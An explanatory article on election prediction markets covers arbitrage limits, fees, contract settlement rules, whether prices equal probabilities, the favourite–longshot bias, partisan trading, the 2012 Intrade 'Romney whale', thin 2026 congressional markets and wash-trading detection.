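Arbitrage, which means buying a set of contracts for less than they are certain to pay, keeps the sweep price within its limits. Suppose the Senate contract costs 51 cents and the sweep rises to 53. A trader can buy Yes on the Senate for 51 cents and No on the sweep for 47, a total of 98. If Democrats lose the Senate, the No contract pays $1. If they win both chambers, the Senate contract pays $1. If they win only the Senate, both contracts pay $1. The trader makes at least 2 cents, and these purchases help to close the gap between the two prices.

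The lower limit works similarly. If the sweep falls to 32 cents while the House is at 84 and the Senate at 51, a trader can buy the sweep for 32 cents, No on the House for 16 and No on the Senate for 49. The three cost 97 cents together, and at least one must pay $1. Between 35 and 51 cents, the House and Senate prices alone offer no such profit, so the sweep price depends on traders' opinions about how closely the two chambers' results are linked.

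The contracts on split control allow a tighter check. Democrats can win the House with or without the Senate, so the contracts on those two outcomes should together cost the same as the House contract. In March the two cost 87 cents together, while the House contract cost 84. A trader could have bought Yes on a Democratic House for 84 cents, No on a Democratic sweep for 50, and No on a Democratic House with a Republican Senate for 63. Exactly two of these three contracts would pay $1 each whatever happened, so the trader would have spent $1.97 for a guaranteed $2.

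Fees are enough to explain why nobody had closed this gap. Kalshi's standard fee for a trader who accepts an existing order is 0.07 × *P* × (1 − *P*) dollars per contract, where *P* is the price. The fee is highest for a 50-cent contract, at 1.75 cents. Fees on the three purchases total about 4.3 cents, which turns a 3-cent gain into a 1.3-cent loss. Traders who post an order and wait for someone to accept it pay about a quarter as much, according to River Markets. They could have kept about 2 cents if others accepted all three orders, but if just one was accepted, they would hold an ordinary bet.

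Spreads have a similar effect, because traders cannot always buy or sell at the headline price. Octagon AI recorded a later set of Kalshi quotes with Yes and No prices for each contract. Buying Yes on all four outcomes cost $1.00 and guaranteed a payment of $1.00. Buying No on all four cost $3.03 and guaranteed $3.00. Neither trade made a profit, even before fees.

Prices of individual races put much looser limits on the Senate price. The six races at 60 cents each imply an average of 3.6 Democratic wins. Democrats could reach that average by winning exactly four races 90% of the time and none otherwise, or by winning all six 20% of the time and three otherwise. A Senate contract at any price from 20 to 90 cents is consistent with the race prices. A trader who thinks the contract should be at 55 cents instead of 65 may be right, but has to take a risk to bet on it.

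Contracts on the exact number of seats would be more useful for arbitrage. Kalshi's *SEATSCONGRESS* allows the exchange to list them, and buying the contract for every total from 51 up would be almost the same as buying Democratic control. But doing so would take dozens of purchases, each with its own spread and fee.

Thin order books limit how much anyone can earn from these trades. In August 2026, the Anti-Corruption Data Collective found that 87% of the congressional markets it examined either had less than $10,000 in bets or had more but very few traders. Four contests, in Texas, Maine, Michigan and Kentucky's 4th district, accounted for 67% of state-level betting. Even the national sweep contract can be thinly traded. A snapshot in Orrery's *Balance of Power* shows about $10,000 of trading on Polymarket's version, priced at 50 cents.

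A party that sweeps Congress must also win the Senate, just as a basketball team that wins by at least two points must also win the game. *Arbitrage Analysis in Polymarket NBA Markets* (2026) examined 8.59 million states of such basketball markets and found 290 episodes in which a trader could have made a guaranteed profit. The median return was about 1%, and the order books were so shallow that only small traders could have exploited these episodes.

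Arbitrage also ties up money. Kalshi's contracts are fully collateralized, as the CFTC notes, so traders put up their entire possible loss in advance. A 3-cent gain on $1.97, held from March until the following February, is a return of 1.5% before fees. Gebele, Mutzel and Matthes (2026), in *Executable Arbitrage and Market Efficiency in Prediction Markets*, found signs that the wait affects arbitrage. If a Polymarket event has four possible outcomes, a trader who holds No on all of them can exchange the set for $3 immediately, while a trader who holds Yes on all four can't collect the $1 owed until the event is settled. In order books from April and May 2026, they found 2,098 episodes in which Yes contracts were too cheap relative to No contracts, and only 36 of the reverse. Kalshi reduces the wait by releasing the part of a trader's stake that the combined positions can no longer lose.

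Gaps between exchanges are harder to close because positions on one don't offset positions on another. On the Friday before the 2026 election, Kalshi priced Democratic control of the Senate at 70% and Polymarket priced it at 73%, according to the Highland County Press. A trader could have bought Yes on Kalshi for 70 cents and No on Polymarket for 27, paying 97 cents for an apparently certain $1. Kalshi's standard fee would have taken about 1.5 cents of the 3-cent gain, and Polymarket now charges fees too. PredictIt takes 10% of the profit on a winning trade, according to Prediction Hunt, so its fee on a winning 27-cent contract would have been 7.3 cents. *Semantic Non-Fungibility and Violations of the Law of One Price* (Gebele and Matthes, 2026) found that equivalent contracts on different exchanges typically stayed 2% to 4% apart even when trading was heavy.

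### What counts as control, and when

Two contracts on "control of the Senate" can also pay out based on different facts. Kalshi's *CONTROL* defines control by who leads each chamber at 10 a.m. Eastern time on February 1 after the election, not by seat counts. The leader is the Speaker in the House and, in the Senate, the President pro tempore, who presides when the vice president is absent and is by custom the longest-serving senator of the majority party. The balance-of-power contract applies the same rules to both chambers on the same date, according to Solflare's *2026 Midterms*, so a trader can combine it with Kalshi's House and Senate contracts without conflicting definitions.

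Polymarket's contract depends on the election result. Under its rules, as reproduced in Accrue's *Balance of Power*, a party controls the House if it wins a majority of voting seats, and the Senate if it has either a majority or half the seats plus the vice presidency. According to The Block, the contract settles once the Associated Press, Fox News and NBC have all called both chambers or, if they disagree, on the official certification. That could be in November, almost three months before Kalshi's date. If control is still unclear, Polymarket uses the party of the first Speaker or Senate majority leader chosen after the election.

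Contracts differ in how they define a majority. ForecastEx, the Interactive Brokers exchange, settled an earlier Senate contract on the party with a majority of the seats listed on Congress.gov, and would have delayed settlement if the chamber had been tied. Another set of Kalshi rules, for contracts on a party gaining or losing its majority, excludes vacant seats from the count.

Independents complicate settlement further. If Seth Bodnar had won in Montana and held the deciding seat, Polymarket would have assigned him to the party he had most recently said he intended to join in the Senate. Kalshi's rules let it consider which party independents choose to sit with, but its payout still depends on the President pro tempore.

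These differences can turn a supposedly certain profit into a loss. Suppose Democrats win exactly 51 Senate seats and Polymarket pays out in November. In January a Democratic senator dies, and a Republican governor appoints a Republican replacement. The Senate is now tied, Vance breaks the tie, and Republicans elect the President pro tempore before February 1. The trader who bought No on Polymarket and Yes on Kalshi loses both bets and the whole 97 cents. This is unlikely, but the profit after Kalshi's fee was only about 1.5 cents, so a 1.5% chance of losing both bets would have reduced the expected profit to about zero.

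## Why a price can differ from the probability traders believe

A trader who thinks Democrats have a 60% chance of winning expects to break even by paying 60 cents for a contract that pays $1 if they win. But traders disagree, and the price that balances their orders depends on both their beliefs and how much each of them stakes. Traders also give up interest on the money they stake, pay fees and face limits on how much they can stake. Any of these can move the price away from the traders' average belief, even if that average is right.

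### How much a price reveals about beliefs

The economist Charles Manski questioned whether there was any sound basis for reading a price as a probability. *Interpreting the Predictions of Prediction Markets* (Manski, 2005) works out the price in a simple market where traders disagree and each has a fixed budget. The traders are risk-neutral, meaning they care only about expected profit, so they put their whole budget on Yes if they think the price is too low and on No if they think it is too high. Manski also assumed that no trader is big enough to move the price alone, and that rich and poor traders hold the same mix of beliefs.

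Suppose the price is 70 cents. Each Yes contract is matched with a No contract, so traders stake 30 cents on No for every 70 cents on Yes. Because everyone stakes everything, 70% of the money must belong to traders who think the chance is above 70%, and 30% to traders who think it is lower. The price doesn't show how far above or below 70% their estimates are.

The average belief could therefore be anywhere between 49% and 91%. It is lowest if the Yes buyers all think the chance is barely above 70% and the No buyers think it is zero, which gives 0.7 × 70% + 0.3 × 0% = 49%. It is highest if the Yes buyers are certain and the No buyers think the chance is just under 70%, which gives 0.7 × 100% + 0.3 × 70% = 91%. In general, if the price is *p*, we can conclude only that the average belief is between *p*² and 2*p* − *p*². This range is widest at 50 cents, where it runs from 25% to 75%. At 95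 cents it runs from 90% to almost 100%.

Prices reach those limits only when traders disagree in very strange ways, but ordinary disagreement also distorts the price in Manski's market. Suppose traders' beliefs are spread evenly from 80% to 100%, with an average of 90%. At a price of 90 cents, half the money would be on each side. But a dollar buys ten No contracts at 10 cents and only 1.1 Yes contracts at 90 cents, so demand for No contracts would far exceed demand for Yes contracts. The two are equal at a price of 83 cents. If beliefs are instead spread evenly from 0% to 20%, with an average of 10%, the price is 17 cents. Favourites are therefore too cheap and longshots too expensive, even if the average belief is correct. Manski notes that Mukhtar Ali suggested this explanation for racetrack odds in 1977.

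Marginal Revolution's *More on what Prediction Markets Mean* (2004) called Manski's paper "something of a red herring". Supporters of prediction markets claim that prices forecast events well, not that they equal the average belief, and Manski didn't offer a better way to combine what traders know. This is a fair defence of markets that have a good record. But if the average belief of 90% in the example is right, the price of 83 cents is also a poor forecast.

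### What changes when traders are cautious

Few people would stake everything they have on a small advantage. In *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities*, Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2006) replied to Manski with a model of traders who have logarithmic utility, so doubling their wealth is worth the same to them however rich they are. At price *p*, a trader with wealth *y* who believes the event has probability *q* buys *y*(*q* − *p*)/(*p*(1 − *p*)) Yes contracts, or No contracts if the result is negative. The table compares two traders who each have $1,000 when the price is 70 cents.

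| Trader's belief | Stakes everything | Logarithmic utility |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1,429 Yes contracts | 476 Yes contracts |
| 60% | 3,333 No contracts | 476 No contracts |

With logarithmic utility, the two traders' orders cancel out because their beliefs are equally far from the price, so the price settles at exactly the average belief. If wealthier traders hold different beliefs from the rest, the price settles at an average weighted by wealth.

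The price changes slightly if traders are more or less cautious than logarithmic utility implies. When Wolfers and Zitzewitz spread traders' beliefs over a range of 10 percentage points, the price was usually within a point of the average belief, except with risk-neutral traders. Wider disagreement made the gaps larger. Less cautious traders move the price towards 50 cents, as in Manski's market. More cautious traders move it towards zero or a dollar, because they bet heavily only when the price is far from their belief, which gives people with extreme views more influence.

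Wolfers and Zitzewitz also tried their model on real prices. On the eve of the 2004 presidential election, a contract on George W. Bush's re-election cost 55 cents on the exchange Tradesports, while polls found that about 62% of people thought Bush was more likely to win than John Kerry. Under a range of assumptions, those two figures implied an average belief between 54% and 59%. This is a weak test because most versions of the model predict only small gaps between price and average belief when the price is near 50 cents. The test also assumes that traders thought like the public.

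Wolfers and Zitzewitz's second test used a contest in which about 1,300 people per game gave probabilities for American football results. The average answers were close to Tradesports prices. Where the two differed, the prices were further from 50 cents, which is the opposite of what Manski's model predicts. But the contestants were not necessarily traders, and Wolfers and Zitzewitz excluded the 40% of players who often answered 0% or 100%.

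Both theoretical results are correct, and which one applies depends on how people bet. Manski accepted that logarithmic utility makes the price equal the average belief, weighted by budget, while Wolfers and Zitzewitz called his example a "worst-case scenario". Wolfers and Zitzewitz's assumptions seem closer to an exchange where people can stake as much as they like. A low cap on stakes makes Manski's more realistic. At a price of 70 cents, a trader with $50,000 in savings and an $850 limit might stake the full $850 whether they believed the chance was 75% or 95%.

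### The cost of waiting to be paid

A trader who buys a contract months before it pays gives up the interest that the money could have earned. Someone who bought a Kalshi control contract in early April 2026 faced a wait of about 300 days, until February 1. If the contract had a 90% chance of paying and the trader could earn 4% a year elsewhere, it was worth

$0.90 ÷ (1 + 0.04 × 300/365) = $0.871

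or about 87 cents. Reading that price as a probability would understate the chance by 3 points.

The No contract, with a 10% chance of paying, would be worth 9.7 cents by the same calculation. The two contracts would then be worth 96.8 cents together, but their buyers must put up a full dollar between them. If everyone agreed on the 90% chance and wanted 4% interest, nobody would trade. Nobody would have a reason to correct a Yes price from 87.1 to 90.3 cents. If buyers of No care less about interest, the price is likely to be near the bottom of that range or below it. They have less reason to care because a No contract ties up only about a seventh as much money as a Yes contract.

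*When Certainty Is Not Worth It* (Gebele and Matthes, 2026) describes a Polymarket contract on whether Jesus Christ would return in 2025. For months, No cost about 96 cents. A trader who spent $1,000 on No would have earned about $42 if it paid, a 4.2% return for locking up the money for most of a year. Yes could therefore cost 4 cents even if no trader thought the chance was 4%.

Gebele and Matthes examined Polymarket contracts that had stayed at 90 cents or more for at least a week without a later reversal. Contracts with longer to wait until payout tended to trade further below a dollar. Adjusting for the interest traders demand for waiting removed between 48% and 88% of that pattern. These figures may be too high, because Gebele and Matthes estimated that interest from the prices of nearly certain contracts, so any remaining doubt about the outcome would have been counted as interest.

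Current exchanges offset much of this cost. Kalshi pays 3.50% a year on cash and open positions to US customers whose balance averages at least $250. Polymarket has paid a 4% "holding reward" on selected long-running contracts, including those on the House, the Senate and the balance of power after the 2026 midterms. Both companies can change their rates. For a Kalshi trader who could earn 4% elsewhere, the cost of waiting falls to about 0.5% a year, and the value of the 90% contract rises to 89.6 cents. A trader who expects to make 10% elsewhere would still pay only about 85 cents.

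### How PredictIt's fees and caps protected bad prices

PredictIt takes 10% of profits and 5% of any withdrawal, and InGame reports that the site kept both fees after its stake cap rose in 2025. Suppose a trader thinks an event has a 70% chance. After the profit fee, the expected gain from buying Yes at price *p* is 0.7 × 0.9 × (1 − *p*) − 0.3*p*, which is positive only below 67.7 cents. Buying No is worthwhile only if Yes costs more than 72.2 cents. Between those prices, the trader has no reason to trade. For someone who deposits money for this one bet and then withdraws it, the range widens to 64–74 cents.

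The fees distort prices more when a market has many candidates. Sethi (2016), in *Fee Structure Distortions in Prediction Markets*, found that PredictIt's latest prices for the party of the next president added up to 108%. A trader could buy No on all three outcomes for $1.96 and receive a guaranteed $2.00. But PredictIt charges its fee on the profit from each winning contract without subtracting the loss on the losing one. If a longshot won, the fee would be about 10 cents, more than twice the 4-cent gain.

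Stershic and Gujral (2020), in *Arbitrage in Political Prediction Markets*, calculated that if the cheapest candidate's Yes contract costs 1 cent on PredictIt, someone who buys an equal number of No contracts on every candidate can't be sure of a profit until the Yes prices add up to $1.11. They also found that prices in PredictIt's market on the winner of the 2016 presidential election added up to more than $1.20 on 433 of 782 days. Prices in the equivalent market on the Iowa Electronic Markets, which charge no trading fees, never reached that level.

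Even when a gap was large enough to cover the fees, the stake cap left one trader little power to correct it. On April 6, 2016, bids for eight possible presidents on PredictIt added up to $1.21. A trader who chose the best number of contracts on each could lock in 13 cents per set after the profit fee, but the $850 cap on each contract limited the total profit to about $113. The 5,000-trader limit could also keep out others who wanted to correct the prices. The CFTC dropped that limit partly because it "can create distortions in the data", according to *CFTC Modifies Relief for Academic Prediction Market*.

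Until October 2015, PredictIt also made traders put up the full cost of every contract, even when they could not lose on all of them. It then began to require only the most they could lose overall. The combined prices of the contracts in a market fell sharply but stayed above $1. By December, the remaining excess in the party nomination markets was about as large as it could be before traders could profit from trading it away after paying the fee. This is better evidence that the fee kept the totals above $1 than the comparison with Iowa, because Iowa also listed fewer candidates and allowed prices in tenths of a cent.

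Contracts on party control should have less of this problem, because they have few possible outcomes. In PredictIt's market on which party would win the presidency in 2016, prices added up to more than $1.20 on only eight of 597 days.

### Makers and takers on Kalshi

PredictIt's rules can't explain distorted prices on Kalshi, which has lower fees and much higher limits. In *Makers and Takers*, Bürgi, Deng and Whelan (2026) examined 46,282 Kalshi contracts on 12,403 events, from the exchange's start in 2021 to April 2025. They included only contracts with at least $1,000 of trading in markets open for at least a day. For each contract, they took the last price before closing and, where available, prices at 24-hour intervals up to ten days earlier. Counting both Yes and No, they had 313,972 prices.

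Events with higher prices happened more often, and prices became more accurate on average as closing approached. But people who bought contracts at 10 cents or less lost over 60% of their money on average, while buyers above 50 cents made small profits. A small error in a low price can cause a large percentage loss. If a 5-cent contract pays 3% of the time, its buyers lose 40%, while those who buy the matching No contract at 95 cents gain only 2.1%. The average contract lost about 20% before fees, even though every dollar one trader lost went to another, because the average counts a 40% loss on 5 cents and a 2.1% gain on 95 cents equally.

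The distortion was much smaller in cents. Bürgi and colleagues fitted a straight line to the average profit on Yes contracts:

Profit in cents = −1.736 + 0.034 × price in cents

According to this line, a 5-cent contract was worth about 3.4 cents, a 70-cent contract 70.6 cents and a 95-cent contract 96.5 cents. If the same pattern held for a 70-cent control contract, the correction would be less than a cent. For political contracts alone, the estimated slope was smaller and too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

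Kalshi records which trader posted each offer (the maker) and which accepted it (the taker). The average return was −9.64% for makers and −31.46% for takers. Takers got worse prices, paid a fee that makers did not yet pay, and bought 56.5% of the contracts that cost 10 cents or less. The fee is also a larger share of the price for cheap contracts, at about 6.7% for a 5-cent contract and 0.35% for a 95-cent one. Makers lost money on cheap contracts too, but gained 2.6% on average on those costing 50 cents or more.

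To explain these returns, Bürgi and colleagues built a model in which traders with different beliefs choose whether to make an offer or take an existing one. For example, a trader might be able to buy Yes immediately for 74 cents plus a fee of 1.35 cents, or offer 71 cents with a 60% chance that someone accepts. A trader who thinks Yes has an 80% chance expects to gain 4.65 cents by taking and 0.6 × 9 = 5.4 cents by making, so making is better. For a trader who thinks the chance is 90%, the expected gains are 14.65 cents by taking and 11.4 cents by making. Taking becomes better when the trader's estimate exceeds about 82%. Takers therefore have the most extreme beliefs and are the most likely to overpay.

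A model with disagreement alone did not fit the data. If beliefs were right on average, makers in the model would profit from takers' mistakes and earn their highest returns on cheap contracts, but real makers lost money on those contracts. Bürgi and colleagues therefore let the average belief lie slightly too close to 50%. The model fitted well when they moved the average belief 9% of the way from the true probability towards 50%, so that traders on average gave a 5% event a 9% chance and a 95% event a 91% chance. In the best-fitting versions, the size of this shift ranged only from 6% to 12%.

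They conclude that some bias in beliefs is necessary to explain the returns, but this also depends on their assumption that each trader buys the same number of contracts. In Manski's model, traders instead spend the same amount of money whichever side they choose, which makes longshots too expensive even when the average belief is unbiased. Real traders may do some of both, so we can't tell from the Kalshi returns how much of the overpricing comes from mistaken beliefs.

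### Why longshots stay overpriced

Some people may knowingly pay too much for a longshot because they enjoy a small chance of a large win. Others overestimate the chance. Either way, correcting the price takes a lot of money for a small reward. If a contract with a 3% chance trades at 5 cents, someone who bets against it puts up 95 cents for an expected profit of 2 cents, before Kalshi's taker fee of about a third of a cent. If the contract takes 300 days to pay and the exchange pays no interest, the trader would earn more, about 3 cents, by putting the same money in a savings account at 4%.

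The interest traders give up while waiting for a payout can't explain much of the overpricing that Bürgi and colleagues found, because all their prices came from the last ten days of trading. At 4% a year, ten days' interest on 95 cents is about a tenth of a cent. They suggest instead that the markets were too small to attract professional investors, or that traders hadn't noticed the pattern. Risk may also deter traders. Makers earned an average of 2.6% on their more expensive contracts, with a standard deviation of 33%. Spreading money over many unrelated contracts would reduce that risk, but bets on midterm races tend to win or lose together. More trading didn't eliminate the distortion, which was somewhat larger in the fifth of contracts with the least trading but hardly varied among the rest.

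Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe (2026), in *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets*, looked for the same pattern in 588 million Polymarket trades from November 2022 to March 2026. Purchases below 10 cents lost 19.3% of the money spent, but the estimate was too uncertain to rule out zero. When they weighted each contract equally, the loss was 6.3% and statistically significant. But when they grouped related contracts, such as all the candidates in one election, and weighted each group equally, longshots gained 4.1%. The losses were concentrated in groups with many contracts and in those that attracted the most money, so a single correction for all longshots would be wrong.

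Their results also count against explanations based only on trading costs. Longshot buyers lost money even in markets without reported fees and in markets where Polymarket's rules reduced the cash needed to bet against several candidates at once. Experienced traders also lost money on longshots. A small group of unusually bad bettors doesn't explain the losses either. The 10% of accounts that most habitually bought longshots made 27% of the next month's purchases of low-priced contracts, but their returns were about the same as those of other longshot buyers.

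## How momentum, partisanship and large bets move prices

Prices also become inaccurate when people buy for reasons that have little to do with the likely result, such as a contract's recent rise or their support for a party. Better-informed traders can profit by betting against them, which pushes the price back. This correction happens only if those traders recognize the mistake, have enough money on the exchange and are willing to risk it.

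### Buying because the price is rising

Traders sometimes buy a contract because its price is rising. One who thinks it is worth 60 cents may still pay 64, hoping to sell at 68. Another may take the rise as a sign that someone else has learned something. Thomas Gruca, who directs the Iowa Electronic Markets, calls this momentum and told The Highland County Press that people buy "not because there's a change in the underlying fundamentals". Gruca suspects it on Kalshi, where he says prices are "jumping all over the place" although little happens from day to day. Such jumps are weak evidence of momentum, because ordinary purchases also cause them when few orders are waiting. A better test is whether price changes later reverse, which researchers have checked for the 2024 election.

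Traders who think the price has risen too far can bet against it, but the rise may make them doubt their own estimate and bet less. For example, a trader with $1,000 and logarithmic utility who puts the chance of Yes at 60% would normally buy 476 No contracts when Yes costs 70 cents. If they suspect that the buyers know something and weight the market price equally with their own estimate, their estimate rises to 65% and they buy only 238. If everyone reasons this way, the pressure pulling the price back is half as strong, even if the original buyers knew nothing.

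The price of an overpriced contract could keep rising until the election result is known, so betting against it is riskier in April than in the last few days of a campaign.

### Betting on one's own side

People tend to expect the candidate they support to win. *Trading Strategies and Market Microstructure* (Rothschild and Sethi, 2015) cites research on the 1980 presidential race, in which more than 80% of each candidate's supporters expected their side to win. Even in 1972, when Richard Nixon won by a landslide, a quarter of George McGovern's voters expected McGovern to win.

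Rothschild and Sethi studied how traders behaved on Intrade, an Irish exchange that stopped trading in 2013. They examined every trade in its market on the winner of the 2012 presidential election, which came to nearly 300,000 transactions by about 6,300 accounts over two years. Of these accounts, 5,906 traded contracts on Barack Obama or Mitt Romney. The table groups those 5,906 accounts by whether their bets favoured one candidate.

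| Type of trader | Share of traders | Share of volume |
|---|---|---|
| Always bet on the same side | 87% | 32% |
| Mostly bet on the same side | 7% | 37% |
| Bet on both sides | 6% | 15% |
| Arbitrage | 1% | 16% |

Traders who always bet on the same side weren't necessarily partisan. More than half of Intrade's accounts made fewer than ten trades, and 12% made only one, so many traders had little chance to switch. A Romney supporter could also have bet only on Obama because they consistently thought his contract was underpriced. Intrade's prices responded quickly to news, and traders who switched sides freely did too little of the trading to explain that on their own.

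Rothschild and Sethi suggest that partisans' trades can make the price reflect news even if no one switches sides. Suppose Obama's supporters think he has a 75% chance of winning, Romney's supporters think Obama has a 60% chance, and both groups have the same amount of money. If they have logarithmic utility, the price is the average, 67.5 cents. Obama then does badly in a debate. His supporters lower their estimate only to 73%, while Romney's lower theirs to 50%. The price falls to 61.5 cents, and Obama's supporters buy more of his contracts because the price is now further below their estimate.

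Opposing biases partly cancel out, so partisanship distorts the price most when one side has much more money. If Romney's supporters had twice as much money in this example, the original price would have been only 2.5 cents lower, at 65 cents. If the two groups' beliefs were 40 points apart instead of 15, the same imbalance would move the price by almost 7 cents.

### Copying other exchanges and reacting to coverage

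Traders on one exchange can use another's price as a guide. This makes prices more accurate when the other exchange has reacted to real news first, but it can also spread a mistake. Suppose a large bet raises Polymarket's price from 60 to 66 cents and market makers on Kalshi raise theirs to match. Both exchanges now show 66 cents, but a single trader caused both rises. Arbitrage between the exchanges can't correct the mistake because their prices are the same. To correct it, someone has to compare the price with outside evidence, such as a poll-based forecast, and bet against it on at least one exchange.

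News coverage can have a similar effect. Since December 2025, prediction markets have partnered with CNBC, CNN, Yahoo Finance and Dow Jones, according to Undark. A report that a party's odds have surged contains no new information about the election, but people who hadn't been watching the market may buy because of it, pushing the price up further and giving reporters another rise to cover. Traders who notice this loop can sell to the new buyers, and the price will fall back if these traders have enough money to meet the demand.

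They also have to consider whether the coverage could change the result. Rothschild and Sethi describe an experiment with more than 23,000 Dutch voters, in which presenting a party as gaining in the polls increased support for it. If voters or donors respond to market prices in the same way, a price rise that began with publicity would become partly justified. But the experiment tested polls rather than market prices, and researchers still dispute how much bandwagon effects matter in real elections.

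### The Romney trader of 2012

One trader in Intrade's 2012 market lost $6.9 million, far more than anyone else. The trader made more than 22,000 transactions, betting only on Romney or against Obama, and held nearly all the contracts until the result. These bets made up about a quarter of all the money bet on Romney over the two years, and a third in the final two weeks. The trader lost close to $4 million in those two weeks, according to Sethi (2013) in *The Romney Whale*.

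The clearest evidence that this trader moved the price comes from election day. That afternoon, Intrade had bids for more than 40,000 Romney contracts at 28% to 30% of their face value, and offers to sell more than 35,000 Obama contracts at 70% to 71%. For several hours these orders kept Intrade's price almost unchanged while Obama's price rose on Betfair. The trader spent over $375,000 in the 90 minutes from 7:30 p.m. Eastern time and then withdrew, after which Intrade's price for Obama quickly rose to match Betfair's.

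Other traders had a strong reason to buy Obama contracts, but not enough cash on Intrade. At 7:30 p.m. it would have taken more than $100,000 to buy the roughly 15,000 contracts on offer at about 70%, and traders couldn't transfer new money to the exchange quickly enough. Arbitrage with Betfair, where Obama's price had been 5 to 10 points higher for months, was also difficult because a trader had to put up the full stake on both exchanges and convert money into pounds.

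Rothschild and Sethi think the trader was probably trying to manipulate the price. A sincere believer in Romney could have got better odds on Betfair. Leaving large orders open while results were coming in was also risky, because better-informed traders could accept them. The trader withdrew just as voting ended in Colorado, the last swing state to close its polls, which fits an attempt to keep Romney's supporters voting. The trader may also have wanted to encourage donors and campaign workers. The entire loss was small compared with the $2.6 billion cost of the 2012 presidential race.

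The trader may also have sincerely believed that Romney would win. An American with that belief might have used Intrade because Betfair was hard to access, and would have held the contracts to the end, as this trader did. About an hour after withdrawing, the trader returned to back Romney at a much lower price. That is hard to explain as an attempt to increase turnout, because voting in the swing states had ended.

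Financial motives seem less likely. A trader could have used Romney contracts to insure other investments, or raised Romney's price in the hope of lifting the stock market. But when Obama's price fell from about 71% to 65% after the first debate, futures on the S&P 500 index of large US companies also fell slightly, so shares did not rise with Romney's chances. Rothschild and Sethi couldn't rule out a hedge against some narrower group of shares.

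Whatever the motive, the distortion was modest for most of the campaign and larger only in the last few hours. It probably had little political effect. Commentators were already discussing a possible "Romney whale" before the election, and anyone who compared Intrade with Betfair could see that Intrade's price was unusual.

### Why many distortions fade

A trader who pushes the price away from the evidence makes it profitable for others to push it back. David Rothschild argues in Undark that well-informed traders can in theory move the price to where they think it should be, however many poorly informed people are trading. The biggest winner on Intrade made $867,059 by betting mainly on Obama. Rothschild and Sethi cite a 2008 study by Rhode and Strumpf as finding that past attempts to manipulate prediction markets were futile.

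Market prices can be good even when some people trade badly. In their study of the Iowa market on the 2020 presidential election, Gruca and Rietz found that many traders made choices that were clearly less profitable than others available to them, yet the market still appeared efficient. Over many events, money should also move from traders with poor judgment to those with better judgment, but this happens slowly with midterms because they are held only once every four years.

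When traders are cautious, the size of the distortion depends on the large bettor's share of the money. If traders have logarithmic utility, a bettor with 20% of the money who values a contract at 75 cents raises the price only to 63 cents when everyone else values it at 60. Smart, Mark and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, found the same relationship in a simulated election market, where the price shift was proportional to the large bettor's share of the money multiplied by the error in their valuation.

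In the simulation, the distortion lasted longer when other traders followed the price or were slow to learn. Traders update by averaging their previous estimate with a new signal about the race, and a typical trader gives the new signal 70% of the weight. A typical trader who starts 10 points too high will on average be 3 points too high after one round. A trader who gives new signals only 10% of the weight takes seven rounds to halve the error.

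These results are encouraging for markets whose traders receive good information. But in every round, the simulated traders get a signal that is right on average, while real traders rely on occasional polls that may all be wrong in the same direction. We therefore can't use the simulation to estimate how quickly a real election market would recover if the polls were biased.

A large bet can also be right. Smart and colleagues mention a French trader who temporarily raised Donald Trump's price on Polymarket in 2024 by betting $45 million on him. Trump won the election. Other traders can see a large order but usually can't tell whether the person behind it has good information, a mistaken belief or a political motive.

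### Thin markets in 2026

Moving the price in an obscure House race takes far less money than the millions the Romney trader spent on one of the world's most popular contracts. The Anti-Corruption Data Collective's *Gambling on Democracy* (2026) examined 7,466 markets on that year's congressional races, up from 463 in 2024, on Kalshi, Polymarket and Polymarket's American exchange. By August 10, people had bet $133 million, but 87% of the markets had less than $10,000 in volume. A $100 bet would have moved the price by at least 5 cents in 69% of those with open orders.

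Few people have a reason to correct such prices. Suppose a contract is worth 30 cents and someone spends $100 on about 285 contracts, raising the price steadily from 30 to 40 cents. A trader who sells the same number as the price falls back to 30 cents can expect to make only about $14 before fees, which hardly pays for the time it takes to learn about the race.

The markets will also be less thin on election day than August figures suggest. By the same point in 2024, people had placed only 8% of the bets they eventually made on congressional races. Contracts on which party will control a chamber attract much more money than most individual races. By October 30, 2026, Kalshi's contract on the Senate had more than $114 million in trading, so a bet the size of a small one on an obscure district would have had little effect on its price.

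Trading on Polymarket, where researchers can see individual wallets, was highly concentrated. The top 1% traded 68% of the volume, and ten wallets alone accounted for 17%. The Collective warns that a small group of unknown people may therefore be setting the odds. Earlier markets were also concentrated, with the top 1% accounting for 83% of the volume in Polymarket's 2024 congressional markets and 67% on Intrade in 2012.

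Traders who account for a large share of volume don't necessarily have a strong opinion about the result. Intrade's busiest account traded almost four million contracts, about twice as many as the Romney trader, but it was exploiting small gaps between prices and never had more than $9,877 at risk. Polymarket's ten biggest wallets bet on 426 of the 470 races, which looks more like market making or automated trading than support for particular candidates. Volume figures alone can't show how much these wallets would gain or lose if Democrats won.

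### A fake poll

Someone who wants to move a price can also try to change what other traders believe. In 2026, a 21-year-old man published fake polls of the Los Angeles mayoral race and elections in Wisconsin and Nevada under the name Median Strategies. Several news organizations reported the figures as real, and Los Angeles mayor Karen Bass shared a poll that showed her doing well. According to Michigan Public's *What a fake poll reveals about worries around prediction markets*, many people immediately suspected a scheme to profit from prediction markets.

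Neither exchange found evidence of one. People familiar with the companies' checks said the man had a Kalshi account but hadn't bet on the races, and apparently had no Polymarket account. He called the polls a social experiment.

Kalshi says that its markets "barely reacted" to the polls and presents this as evidence that traders filter out false information. Traders have more reason than a campaign to check a flattering poll, because they lose money if they trade on it and it is wrong. But prices would also have stayed still if few traders had noticed the polls. Amanda Fischer of Better Markets, a financial reform advocacy group, argues that prediction markets are easy to manipulate and that exchanges catch manipulators only afterwards.

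Kalshi also cites its own study of the Los Angeles mayoral primary, in which a trader bet more than $1 million on the Republican Spencer Pratt. The company says the bet moved the odds for only nine seconds. If so, other traders in that market were ready to sell as soon as the price rose. Traders might not be as ready to sell in the market for a House district where $100 moves the price by 5 cents.

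### Trading with oneself

In wash trading, one person controls both sides of a trade, or two people cooperate, so that money appears to change hands although nobody takes on any risk. US law prohibits it. Wash trading was cheap on Polymarket's main exchange because people could open many anonymous wallets and for years paid no trading fees. Traders also expected the company to create its own cryptocurrency and give it to active users, so they could be rewarded for wash trading.

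*Network-Based Detection of Wash Trading* (Sirolly, Ma and colleagues, 2026) looks for groups of wallets that repeatedly open and close positions with one another. The method scores each wallet by how often it closes its positions, then repeatedly averages that score with those of its trading partners. For example, a market maker that always closes its positions starts with a score of 1. If its partners are ordinary traders with scores of 0, and its own score and its partners' average count equally, its score falls to 0.5 after one round. A wash trader whose partners also score 1 stays at 1.

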